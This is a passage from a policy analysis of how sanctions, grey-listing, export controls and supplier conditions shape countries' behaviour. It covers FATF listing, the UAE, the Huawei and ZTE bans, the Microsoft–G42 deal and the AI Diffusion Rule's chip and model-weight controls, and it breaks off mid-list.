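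To see whether this mattered, they first removed the control variables but kept the same small sample, and the effect of listing hardly changed. When they then added the missing countries back, the effect disappeared. Listing also had no clear effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds, which investors can sell faster than they can move deposits. Without the controls, their result is only a correlation, but it shows that Morse's finding on bank flows depended heavily on which countries were in the sample.

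Later research has found some harm. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It compares flows just before and just after FATF's announcements, which makes slower economic changes a less likely explanation. After a country leaves the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss is recovered. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) finds that blacklisting lowered GDP per person in some countries. But it also finds that banks lost no money after news of their involvement in laundering investigations, and concludes that politics has done more than economics to drive countries to adopt anti-money-laundering laws.

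The size of the financial penalty is therefore uncertain and probably varies a lot between countries. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks barely changed in response to the grey list, then fell sharply when FATF threatened to move the country to a harsher one. Banks can also consult dozens of other lists and buy risk profiles of individual clients, so they may often learn little new from FATF's list.

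Case-Ruchala and Nance did not test Morse's finding about laws, so their results don't undermine it. A government that expects to lose foreign business may change its laws even if the business would have stayed. But the threat weakens if enough countries ignore the list and find that little happens.

Where banks did leave, they often hurt people who had nothing to do with the problem. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, Morse said, and for a time Vanuatu and Nauru had none willing to serve them. Anti-money-laundering costs were one cause, and new rules on how much capital banks must hold were another. Even so, FATF has since had to urge banks not to abandon entire countries. It had given private companies a reason to avoid risky customers, but it couldn't control how widely they did so.

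### The United Arab Emirates on the grey list

FATF usually lists poorer countries with less financial influence. The United Arab Emirates is a harder test because it is rich and well connected, and it profits from being an easy place to bring money. FATF examined it in 2020 and put it on the grey list on March 4, 2022. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), a law firm, says removal required the country to carry out its action plan in full. FATF removed it on February 23, 2024.

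The UAE had changed several institutions by then. Investment International reports that FATF recognized a new executive office to coordinate work against money laundering, a special court for financial crime, and new guidelines for banks and other businesses. After the removal, the government also issued a new money-laundering law, Federal Decree-Law No. 10 of 2025. The country had another FATF evaluation coming, and *Abdullah bin Zayed chairs meeting on anti-money laundering, countering financing of terrorism* (Emirates 24|7, June 2026) reported that officials were reviewing its progress. FATF keeps evaluating countries after they leave the list, and a supplier that wants a client to keep its promises could copy this practice.

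The government's own figures, from Emirates 24|7's *UAE records strong AML/CFT/CPF performance in 2025* (2026), show a lot more enforcement.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and other legal entities with no information on their real owners | 4,038 | 336 |
| Risk-based inspections | 155,000 | 239,000 |
| Money-laundering cases handled by law enforcement | 646 | 942 |
| Foreign requests for extradition | 446 | 559 |

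Authorities also confiscated 4.23 billion dirhams, about $1.15 billion, in 2025. These numbers come from the committee responsible for the work, and most of them measure enforcement activity. More inspections and cases could mean that the state is catching more launderers, or that more people are laundering money. The ownership information on file may also be false.

Critics thought FATF had removed the UAE from its list too soon. The EU still had the country on its own high-risk list at the time (Reuters 2024). The European Parliament voted against removing it in April 2024, and the EU did so only in 2025. In May 2024 a group of news organizations led by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project published *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation of leaked property records that found alleged drug traffickers, people accused of laundering money and people under international sanctions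 among the owners of homes in Dubai. Most of the records dated from 2020 and 2022, so they can't show how much the reforms achieved. But they do show that the UAE's real estate market had a problem that new offices and guidelines wouldn't fix on their own.

### Whether anyone obeys the rules

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman tested whether businesses follow rules like these by observing how firms that set up companies for a fee dealt with suspicious customers. FATF's standards require these firms to establish who their customers really are, because criminals use anonymous shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, to hide money.

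*Global Shell Games* (2012) describes an experiment in which researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, varying the emails at random so that some customers looked harmless and others appeared to pose a risk of corruption or terrorism. They counted a firm as compliant if it asked for proper identity documents.

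In 48 percent of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich OECD countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones. Telling a firm about the international rules made it no more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents.

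These percentages cover only firms that replied. A firm that ignored the email may have been suspicious of it or may have missed it. The experiment also took place before most countries had much experience with FATF's current listing system, so it measures how well these rules worked around 2010 rather than today.

The good performance of the tax havens suggests that countries don't adopt these laws only for show. FATF's first lists of uncooperative countries, published in 2000 and 2001, included several well-known havens, such as the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. Firms there had seen what international pressure could do to their business, while American firms had not, because nobody was in a position to threaten the United States. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and havens may simply have more experienced firms, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that outside pressure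 never changes behavior.

The United States has also been slow to adopt the rule it helped spread. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required many companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. FATF does examine its most powerful members, and its team visited the United States in March 2026 (FATF 2026). But a bank in London can hardly treat the whole American financial system as too risky, so a bad grade would hurt the United States much less than it would hurt Kenya.

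A compute supplier that required clients to pass AI testing laws could run into the same gap between law and practice. It could easily check whether a client had passed a law, but to find out whether companies tested their models properly, it would need something like the researchers' fake customers, or inspectors with access to the models. Clients could also fairly question the requirement if the supplier's own developers had no such duty.

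### Are countries leaving the dollar?

American officials have worried for years that using financial power too often would drive other countries away. Farrell and Newman, in *The Wrong Way to Punish Iran*, cite a warning from Jack Lew, Treasury secretary from 2013 to 2017, that countries might look for alternatives to the dollar and SWIFT if America took its power for granted. In August 2018 Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, proposed that Europe build its own payment channels and an equivalent of SWIFT.

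In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX so that businesses could trade with Iran without sending dollars through American banks. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. The main problem was that large European exporters that used it could still face secondary sanctions, and European governments couldn't protect them. Most of these exporters had far more business in the United States than in Iran. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Introducing a New Paper on 'Weaponized Interdependence'*, describe a proposal that Europe should also investigate its own companies for complying too readily with American threats.

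China has made more progress with its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which clears payments in yuan. The system's yearly volume more than doubled between 2021, the year before the Russian cut-off, and 2024, when it handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion). Russia started building its own messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians first talked of removing the country from SWIFT, and Russia now does most of its trade with China in yuan and rubles. Both countries had other reasons for these changes, and China had wanted a bigger international role for its currency well before 2022. But the timing of Russia's efforts leaves little doubt that the threat of exclusion was a major cause of them.

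These systems are still small compared with those for dollar payments. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for large dollar payments, handles around $1.8 trillion a day, so it clears as much in about 14 working days as CIPS did in all of 2024. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions over SWIFT, so CIPS doesn't fully protect them from a cut-off.

An alternative to the dollar can be small and still help a country survive a cut-off, as long as it can pay for that country's imports. Russia pays for many of its imports in yuan, but it still depends on foreign banks to handle the payments. In December 2023, President Biden authorized sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry, and over the following months many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, including payments in yuan. The United States had no direct control over the yuan payments,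 but it could threaten the banks because they needed dollars for the rest of their business.

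## The campaign against Huawei and ZTE in telecom

As with compute, most countries buy mobile network equipment from a few foreign companies and then rely on them for years. Two of these companies, Huawei and ZTE, are Chinese. In 2018 the US government nearly put ZTE out of business by banning it from buying American parts. It also began asking other countries to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Cutting off parts and chips had more effect than asking, though it didn't work everywhere.

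### What a network supplier can see and stop

A mobile network has two main parts, the access network and the core. The access network is the masts and base stations that phones connect to. The core checks who each user is, routes calls and data, keeps billing records, and includes the systems that carry out lawful wiretaps. Someone who controls the core can therefore find out who is calling whom, listen in, or shut down service.

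A supplier writes the software for the equipment it has sold and sends the updates, and its engineers help fix faults. Some operators also pay the supplier to run parts of the network. The supplier doesn't automatically control the equipment, but a hostile one could hide a flaw in an update, misuse its engineers' access, or stop providing support.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (2020) gave several reasons for treating Huawei as a high-risk supplier. One was that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 could force the company to act against Britain, though Huawei has always said it would resist pressure from the Chinese government. Another was Huawei's poor engineering, which is dangerous even if the company is honest, because any hacker can exploit a careless mistake. The case against Huawei was mainly about what China could make it do. Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?*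 (2019) notes that years of British oversight had never found evidence of malicious Chinese state activity through its equipment.

The United States had already used its own companies in this way. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about PRISM, a program that collected foreigners' emails and other data from American internet companies. Other documents indicated that the agency had spied on allied leaders, including Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel. PRISM could work even if the companies meant their customers no harm, because they held the data and had to obey American law, just as Huawei has to obey Chinese law. The leaks made American warnings about Huawei look hypocritical, but they also showed that the danger was real.

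### ZTE loses its American parts

In March 2017 ZTE admitted to 380 violations of US export rules. It had used American equipment to build networks in Iran, shipped goods to North Korea, and set up a team of employees to destroy the evidence. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of which the government suspended. The Commerce Department also suspended a seven-year ban on ZTE's access to American goods and technology, on the condition that ZTE committed no more violations.

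ZTE then lied to the US government about how it had disciplined its staff. It said it had taken or would take action against 39 employees involved in the scheme. However, all but one of them received their bonuses for 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. ZTE sent the promised letters of reprimand only after the bureau asked about them in February 2018. In its defense, ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. The bureau activated the full seven-year ban on April 15.

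American companies made an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its phones, according to JD Supra. Most of the parts were unaffected, but the phones could not work without their main chip. The ban also covered off-the-shelf parts and commercial software. On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased, although it still had enough cash.

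In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and to put $400 million in escrow, which it could lose if it broke the new terms. It also agreed to replace its entire management team, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). For ten years it would have to employ compliance coordinators selected by the Bureau of Industry and Security and answerable to it, as Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018) explains. The bureau lifted the ban on July 13, about three months after imposing it. The bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) allowed it to impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE broke the terms again.

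The threat of a ban had not kept ZTE honest, perhaps because the company didn't expect anyone to check its bonus payments. The ban itself got results within weeks because ZTE had no time to find other suppliers and could meet the US government's demands. A company can replace its managers much more easily than a government can give up a nuclear program. Politics also helped ZTE. In May, during trade talks with China, President Trump said he was working to get the company back into business.

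ZTE accepted outside control in the settlement, but it's harder to tell whether its employees behaved differently afterwards. The coordinators were there to make ZTE follow American export law and had no duty to make its equipment safer for the countries that bought it.

### Washington asks and Britain partly agrees

A US congressional committee called Huawei a national security threat in 2012. From 2018, American officials asked allied governments to exclude the company from their 5G networks. *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned countries they could lose intelligence sharing and military ties if they used Huawei's equipment.

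Australia banned Huawei from 5G in August 2018, and Japan excluded it from official contracts that December. Australia's ban was inexpensive because its national infrastructure had been largely free of Huawei equipment since 2012. But Britain had been buying from Huawei since 2005, and Chatham House said that removing the existing equipment would be very expensive and could delay 5G by years.

In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply some of its 5G equipment. Huawei could not supply the network core or equipment near certain sensitive sites, and it could supply at most 35 percent of the access network. The cap applied to both the number of base stations and the traffic they carried, so an operator couldn't get around it by using Huawei only at its busiest sites. The National Cyber Security Centre chose a cap rather than a ban because it also wanted networks to have more than one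 supplier.

Huawei also had to keep submitting products to a testing center in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the center, but the NCSC directed its work. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British think tank RUSI, argues that the January decision followed valid principles of cyber risk management.

Britain made this decision after more than a year of pressure from its closest intelligence partner. Even the limits may have owed little to that pressure, since the NCSC said it had long advised operators to restrict high-risk suppliers and that most already did.

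### The chip rule

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant exporters needed a license to sell it American goods. But this hurt Huawei less than American officials had hoped. In most cases the restriction didn't apply to foreign-made products with 25 percent or less American content. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips to replace many of the American ones.

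HiSilicon still relied on American software to design its chips and on foreign factories with American machines to make them. On May 15, 2020, the US government changed its rules to exploit this dependence. A foreign factory now needed an American license to supply Huawei with a chip if Huawei had designed it and the factory made it with certain American equipment, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. The 25 percent threshold no longer helped Huawei, because the new rule applied regardless of how much American technology went into the chip.

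The NCSC considered two options for Huawei. The company could redesign its products around standard chips from other companies, but this was risky, and the United States could easily change the rule to block those chips too. Or it could try to make chips without any American technology, which the NCSC called a "truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. Either way, Britain would have to check unfamiliar equipment that Huawei had designed in a hurry. In August the United States did extend the rule to other companies' chips, as the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* describes.

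The American chip rule from May also disabled the Banbury testing center, which Britain used to check its own networks. The center was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so the NCSC concluded that Huawei could no longer send it the affected equipment or designs. The NCSC started working with Huawei to move the center into a separate company.

### Why Britain changed its mind

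On July 14, 2020, Britain announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the decision to the American chip rule's effect on the security of Huawei's products.

This explanation is plausible because the American warnings about spying were much the same in July as in January, while the chip rule was new. The NCSC's revised advice also depended on the rule. The agency was still willing to oversee 5G equipment that Huawei did not have to redesign, but advised operators not to buy any that the sanctions affected.

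But other things had changed since January. In March a group of Conservative MPs had rebelled against the government over Huawei, and in June China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Ministers also went further than the NCSC's advice required by ordering operators to remove older 5G equipment. The chip rule explains the ban on new purchases well, but politics probably contributed to the order to remove equipment that the NCSC was still willing to oversee.

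With the chip rule, the United States made Huawei a less reliable supplier and left Britain to draw its own conclusions. It didn't have to make threats or promises that Britain would believe, but this approach works only against a rival that needs American technology.

Persuasion won many supporters but produced less obvious change. In August 2020, a month after Britain's reversal, Pompeo launched the Clean Network, a program to keep Chinese companies out of other countries' telecom networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. By November, 53 countries and 180 telecom companies had joined, according to *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data*.

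The program achieved less than these numbers suggest. Members joined by making political declarations (PISM, a Polish research institute, *The Clean Network Initiative as an Element of the U.S.-China Competition*). The State Department also counted adoption of the EU's 5G toolbox, a set of security measures published in January, as meeting its criteria (US Department of State, *The Transatlantic Alliance Goes Clean*, 2020). Brazil's government declared its support for the Clean Network, but in October 2021 Christie and colleagues still classified the country as open to Huawei.

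### The Gulf states keep Huawei

In September 2019 Ajit Pai, the head of the US telecom regulator, raised concerns about Huawei during a visit to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. All three were using Huawei equipment, according to ChannelE2E, which summarized a Reuters report. Two years later, Christie and colleagues placed all five Gulf states they studied in the category most accepting of Huawei.

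The United States had an arms sale to bargain with in the UAE. The $23 billion package included up to 50 F-35 fighter jets, 18 Reaper drones and about $10 billion in munitions, according to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*. The Biden administration tried to attach security requirements to protect the F-35 from Chinese espionage, as C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance* reports. American concerns, including the UAE's use of Huawei 5G equipment, slowed the sale.

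The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. BusinessLIVE's *UAE suspends talks on fighter jets purchase in $23bn weapons deal* (2021) quotes an Emirati official who blamed technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of costs and benefits. Huawei was therefore only part of the dispute. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) argues that the UAE was also buying French Rafale jets to press Washington to drop its remaining conditions.

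That didn't get the UAE its F-35s. The sale was still stalled in May 2024 (Gosselin-Malo, 2024, *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting*). But the UAE had another supplier, which made losing the American jets matter less. In October 2026 it agreed to a deal with France involving a newer Rafale, the F5 (Rahman and Rose, 2026, *UAE and France deepen defence ties with Rafale F5 fighter-jet deal*).

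Saudi Arabia may get the F-35 even though it still uses Huawei equipment. *F-35 Sale To Saudi Arabia Approved By State Department* (Altman, 2026) reports that the department approved a proposed $24 billion sale in September 2026. It did so despite Pentagon assessments, described in Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026), that the country's military ties with China and its Chinese telecom equipment could expose the jet's systems. The United States has pressed Saudi Arabia about Huawei since 2019, yet the company still supplies the Saudi operator STC's 5G network, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. The US government could still attach conditions before it delivers any jets, but the approval makes it harder to convince other countries that using Huawei will keep them from getting American weapons.

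The chip rule also applied to Huawei's equipment for the Gulf, but it didn't drive customers there away. One likely reason is that Britain accepted Huawei only while the NCSC could vouch for its products, whereas a buyer without that requirement could take redesigned equipment as long as it arrived and worked. G42, the UAE's best-known AI company, later gave up Huawei equipment as part of a deal with Microsoft, but it stood to gain access to American AI chips and models.

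### Which countries restricted Huawei

Christie and colleagues used news reports to classify how 70 countries with large or medium-sized economies treated Huawei as of October 15, 2021. Eighteen used its 5G equipment without apparent restrictions and 23 were open to doing so. Another 23 either had considerable restrictions or had operators that mostly chose other suppliers. The other six had a full ban. More than half of the countries were still open to Huawei after three years of American pressure.

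They then tested which features of a country predicted its position. Countries with larger economies and military budgets were more likely to reject Huawei, and countries that imported more from China were somewhat more likely to accept it. Trade with the United States made no clear difference. The best predictors were military ties to the United States, especially the number of American troops in the country. The table gives the predicted chances for countries at each extreme, with the other military ties held at their averages.

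| | Chance of unrestricted use | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Not a US ally or partner | 41% | 2% |
| US ally or partner | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest US troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most US troops | 5% | 25% |
| No arms imports from the US | 31% | 4% |
| Highest share of arms from the US | 8% | 18% |

A master's thesis by Li also found that arms transfers were pivotal in countries' decisions. This fits the idea that countries listen to the United States when they rely on it for protection, but doesn't prove it. American allies also tend to be richer and more worried about China, so they might have rejected Huawei without being asked. Christie and colleagues tested military ties, national power and trade in three separate models, so their estimates for troops and arms don't control for a country's wealth.

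The classification is also rough in places. Poland and the Czech Republic both signed security agreements with the United States that effectively excluded Huawei, but only Poland is classified as having a full ban. The Gulf states don't fit the pattern well either. Qatar and Kuwait host thousands of American troops, yet both chose Huawei for 5G. These states are among the richest buyers of American AI chips, so they matter more for compute than their size suggests.

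Some countries have changed position since 2021. Türk Telekom signed an agreement with Huawei in March 2022 to develop Turkey's 5G network, and Canada banned the company from its own 5G network that May. In 2024 German operators agreed to remove Chinese components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, with a later deadline for some of the software that manages the access network. British operators have until the end of 2027 to finish removing Huawei from 5G. Rühlig (2025), who studies Huawei in Europe with Germany as his main case, describes the debate as still evolving.

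### Safer networks or a different supplier?

The American campaign was mostly about replacing Huawei and ZTE as suppliers, which operators could do by buying from Nokia or Ericsson and otherwise carrying on as before. Countries partly did this and partly adopted general security standards, which are meant to make networks harder to attack no matter who supplies them.

Britain offers the best evidence that the rules improved more generally. In July 2019, the government published the findings of a telecom supply chain review and announced that all operators would have to raise their security standards. The NCSC kept these requirements separate from its limits on Huawei. The general rules were meant to make attacks from any source less likely and less harmful, but not to remove the special risks of a high-risk supplier. Parliament passed a telecom security law in 2021, and ministers used its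 powers the following year to make Huawei's removal a legal requirement, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*.

The dispute over Huawei may have made these reforms more urgent. But Britain had planned the general rules before the chip rule existed, and would have needed them even if it had never bought from Huawei. The EU's toolbox also combined security measures for operators with assessments of each supplier's risk. A Huawei spokesperson told TechNode that the company wanted security standards that put all vendors under the same scrutiny (*More European countries are turning their backs on Huawei*, 2020). Huawei had an obvious interest in such a rule, but it would be closer to a true safety standard than a ban on Chinese equipment would.

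The Clean Network's main criterion was whether a supplier was trustworthy, and it focused chiefly on Chinese companies. An operator could meet that criterion with badly protected equipment from Nokia. In their study, Christie and colleagues count Norway and Portugal as rejecting Huawei because the countries' main operators chose other suppliers, although neither government had banned Huawei. Those purchases don't show how well the operators protect their networks.

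The campaign may even have made some networks less secure. The NCSC thought it highly likely that equipment built without American technology would have significantly more quality problems, because Huawei would have to use new and untested tools under extreme time pressure. Countries that stayed with Huawei would bear that risk. Huawei's engineering was already weak. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021), which oversaw the Banbury center, reported that the company had made progress on specific flaws in 2020 but had not improved its overall quality.

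Banning one supplier does not guarantee a network's security. Chatham House described US infrastructure as largely free of Huawei since 2012. Yet in 2024 the US government disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecom companies, stolen customers' call records, and copied some of the information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

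## Microsoft's G42 deal and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United Arab Emirates kept Huawei in its phone networks despite years of American pressure, but in 2024 its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Huawei's equipment from its own systems. In return, G42 got an investment from Microsoft and a way to get American AI chips. In January 2025 the US government issued a more ambitious rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on chip exports to almost every country. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to start following it.

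### G42 under pressure

G42 is a holding company in Abu Dhabi with businesses in AI, cloud computing and health care. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so American sanctions on G42 would have been close to sanctions on the Emirati state.

G42 had used Huawei hardware, owned a stake in TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI. American intelligence officials raised concerns about these ties in a series of classified assessments, according to *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald. In January 2024, the chairman of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, which already included Huawei (Dent and Rumley, 2024, *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*).

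By then the United States could also withhold chips from the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that in October 2023 the license requirement for advanced chips was extended to more countries, including group D:4, which contains the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which draws on a research trip to the country in late 2024, quotes an Emirati official who complained about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors".

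G42 reached an understanding with the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). In December 2023, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said publicly that the company could not work with both sides. In February 2024, its investment arm said it had sold all its investments in China.

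A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its Chinese holdings "willingly". G42 may have expected better business with American partners, but it was also under threat of US punishment. The two motives are hard to separate because the United States controlled both the punishment and access to the chips.

### The assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its technology onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to broker the deal and that Microsoft would get much of its money back in fees for cloud services.

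Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they wrote in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gives assurances to its own government, but no government is a party to the agreement. Raimondo said she was comfortable with it, though the two countries had not signed a separate accord.

The companies have said little about what the agreement requires on AI safety. Microsoft (2024) describes a binding agreement to apply best practices to "ensure the secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". It also mentions a commitment to comply with laws on "responsible AI", but doesn't name any test that a model would have to pass. In November 2025 Microsoft said the agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI, and checks on customers.

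The public knows the agreement through descriptions like these and through press reports. The safeguards were still secret in May 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters story based partly on an interview with Smith. Most of the disclosed terms are security conditions. G42 must remove Huawei equipment, check who its customers are, and stop Chinese companies from using Microsoft's technology to train AI. It also needs permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

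Two of the known terms are closer to safety standards. One forbids G42 to use the technology for surveillance, which would harm the people being watched no matter who owned the chips. The other concerns Microsoft's responsible AI policies, which cover how developers design and use AI applications and include red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) says that G42 was adopting these policies because of the partnership and its commitments to the two governments. G42 later published its own safety framework.

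Microsoft can audit how G42 uses its technology and impose financial penalties. If G42 refuses to pay, Microsoft can go to arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court and seize G42's assets in many countries. These are strong contractual powers, but Microsoft owns part of G42 and earns money from it, so it has reasons not to audit too closely. In the Israeli case, Microsoft found evidence of surveillance only after a newspaper had reported it.

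The US government can't enforce the contract, but it can refuse to license more chips. CSIS points out that license conditions could in theory secure commitments on responsible AI as well as on cybersecurity. The White House seems to have cared mainly about China. Lim (2024) reports in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that the White House liked the deal because it pushed Huawei out of G42.

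### What G42 changed

G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. A G42 representative admitted that much of it had already lost a lot of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being thrown out.

The researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 had built for Microsoft. They thought its security looked like that of a typical American commercial data center, but they couldn't fully verify G42's claims and doubted that commercial security would stop a determined state. The UAE government paid for travel and lodging for some of them, but it didn't fund the research or see the paper before publication.

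G42's sale of its Chinese investments is less impressive. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that they had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. Other Emirati companies didn't follow G42's example. The state-owned telecom company e&, for instance, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024, and it owned 40 percent of the company building Microsoft's data centers in the UAE.

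Members of Congress worried that China could still get American technology through G42. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) calls for an intelligence assessment before the deal goes ahead. It discusses Chinese surveillance and military research but does not cover how G42 would test its own models.

Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that concerns about China delayed approval of chip exports to a Microsoft-run site until late 2024. Microsoft says that the Biden administration's licenses let it bring in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 design. That is roughly 6,800 H100s by the US government's measure of chip power.

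G42 had much more than this to gain. Its executives told CSIS that they hoped to build about 5 gigawatts of data centers in the UAE. CSIS estimates that the AI chips for one gigawatt cost $20 billion to $24 billion, so G42 wanted at least $100 billion worth of chips. Even if its old Huawei equipment really was worth $2 billion, giving it up was a small loss compared with getting those chips.

The best evidence of leverage would be a specific demand followed by a costly change, and the G42 case comes close. G42 threw out working equipment after the US government told it to choose between suppliers. But this evidence covers only one company's choice of suppliers. There is much less evidence that American pressure changed how G42 builds or tests AI. The commitment to responsible AI came with the deal, but nobody has reported that G42 resisted it or that the US government would have blocked the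 chips without it.

This leverage also depends on the United States staying ahead in AI. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that they were willing to break with China in AI because American technology was better. A Microsoft executive claimed that the UAE would soon find it too hard to switch back, but CSIS was skeptical. G42 was already buying from several American chip designers and writing software to run its services on different chips.

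### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. It also imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models (models whose developers have not published the weights).

| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
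|---|---|---|
| 18 favored allies | Usually no license needed, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain limits | Usually no license needed, if the recipient took specified security measures |
| Most other countries | Licenses normally available up to a national cap | Licenses normally refused |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Licenses normally refused | Licenses normally refused |

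The favored allies were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose places whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from leaking, and where companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Neither criterion concerned AI safety laws, and 17 of the EU's 27 members were left off the list even though the EU had passed its AI Act the year before.

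About 120 countries faced caps on chip imports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Each could import chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count toward the cap, and a single buyer could get the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, as long as the seller notified the bureau.

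The caps were also meant to make buyers accept American conditions. Suppose a cloud company in Corvania, the invented country from earlier, wanted 200,000 H100s by 2027. All of Corvania could get only 50,000 through ordinary licenses. If its government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips, the United States could double that cap to 100,000. But if the company was approved as a "validated end user", it could have up to 320,000 there by 2027, and they wouldn't count toward the national cap.

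The bureau set the limits for approved companies so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. A G42 executive had told CSIS that the United States could do something similar, for example by keeping its newest chips to itself for six months before exporting them.

### The control on model weights

The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The bureau used training compute as a rough guide to a model's abilities, because models trained with more compute generally perform better. It said it would consider better measures as they became available.

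A country at its cap could have reached this threshold. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, 50,000 of them would pass 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The rule would then have applied to the resulting model even if no American had worked on it, because American export rules covered the chips that trained it.

The rule exempted open-weight models. The bureau thought their benefits outweighed their risks for now, partly because independent researchers could use them to study AI safety. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since a hostile government would have little reason to steal a worse model than it could download for free. The rule placed no new limits on using a model over the internet. A company in Corvania could still send requests to the most powerful American models, but it couldn't hold a copy of their weights.

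The bureau did give some safety reasons for controlling weights. Developers build safeguards into models so that they refuse to help with things like biological weapons, and anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. The bureau also argued that spreading advanced AI in stages would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop protections, though the delay itself did not require anyone to do this.

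### What approved data centers had to do

A data center company could apply for one of two kinds of approved status. Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 favored allies, and covered data centers almost anywhere. National status was for companies from most other countries, and limited how much computing power they could have in each country where they operated. Several government agencies would review each application. The main requirements were:

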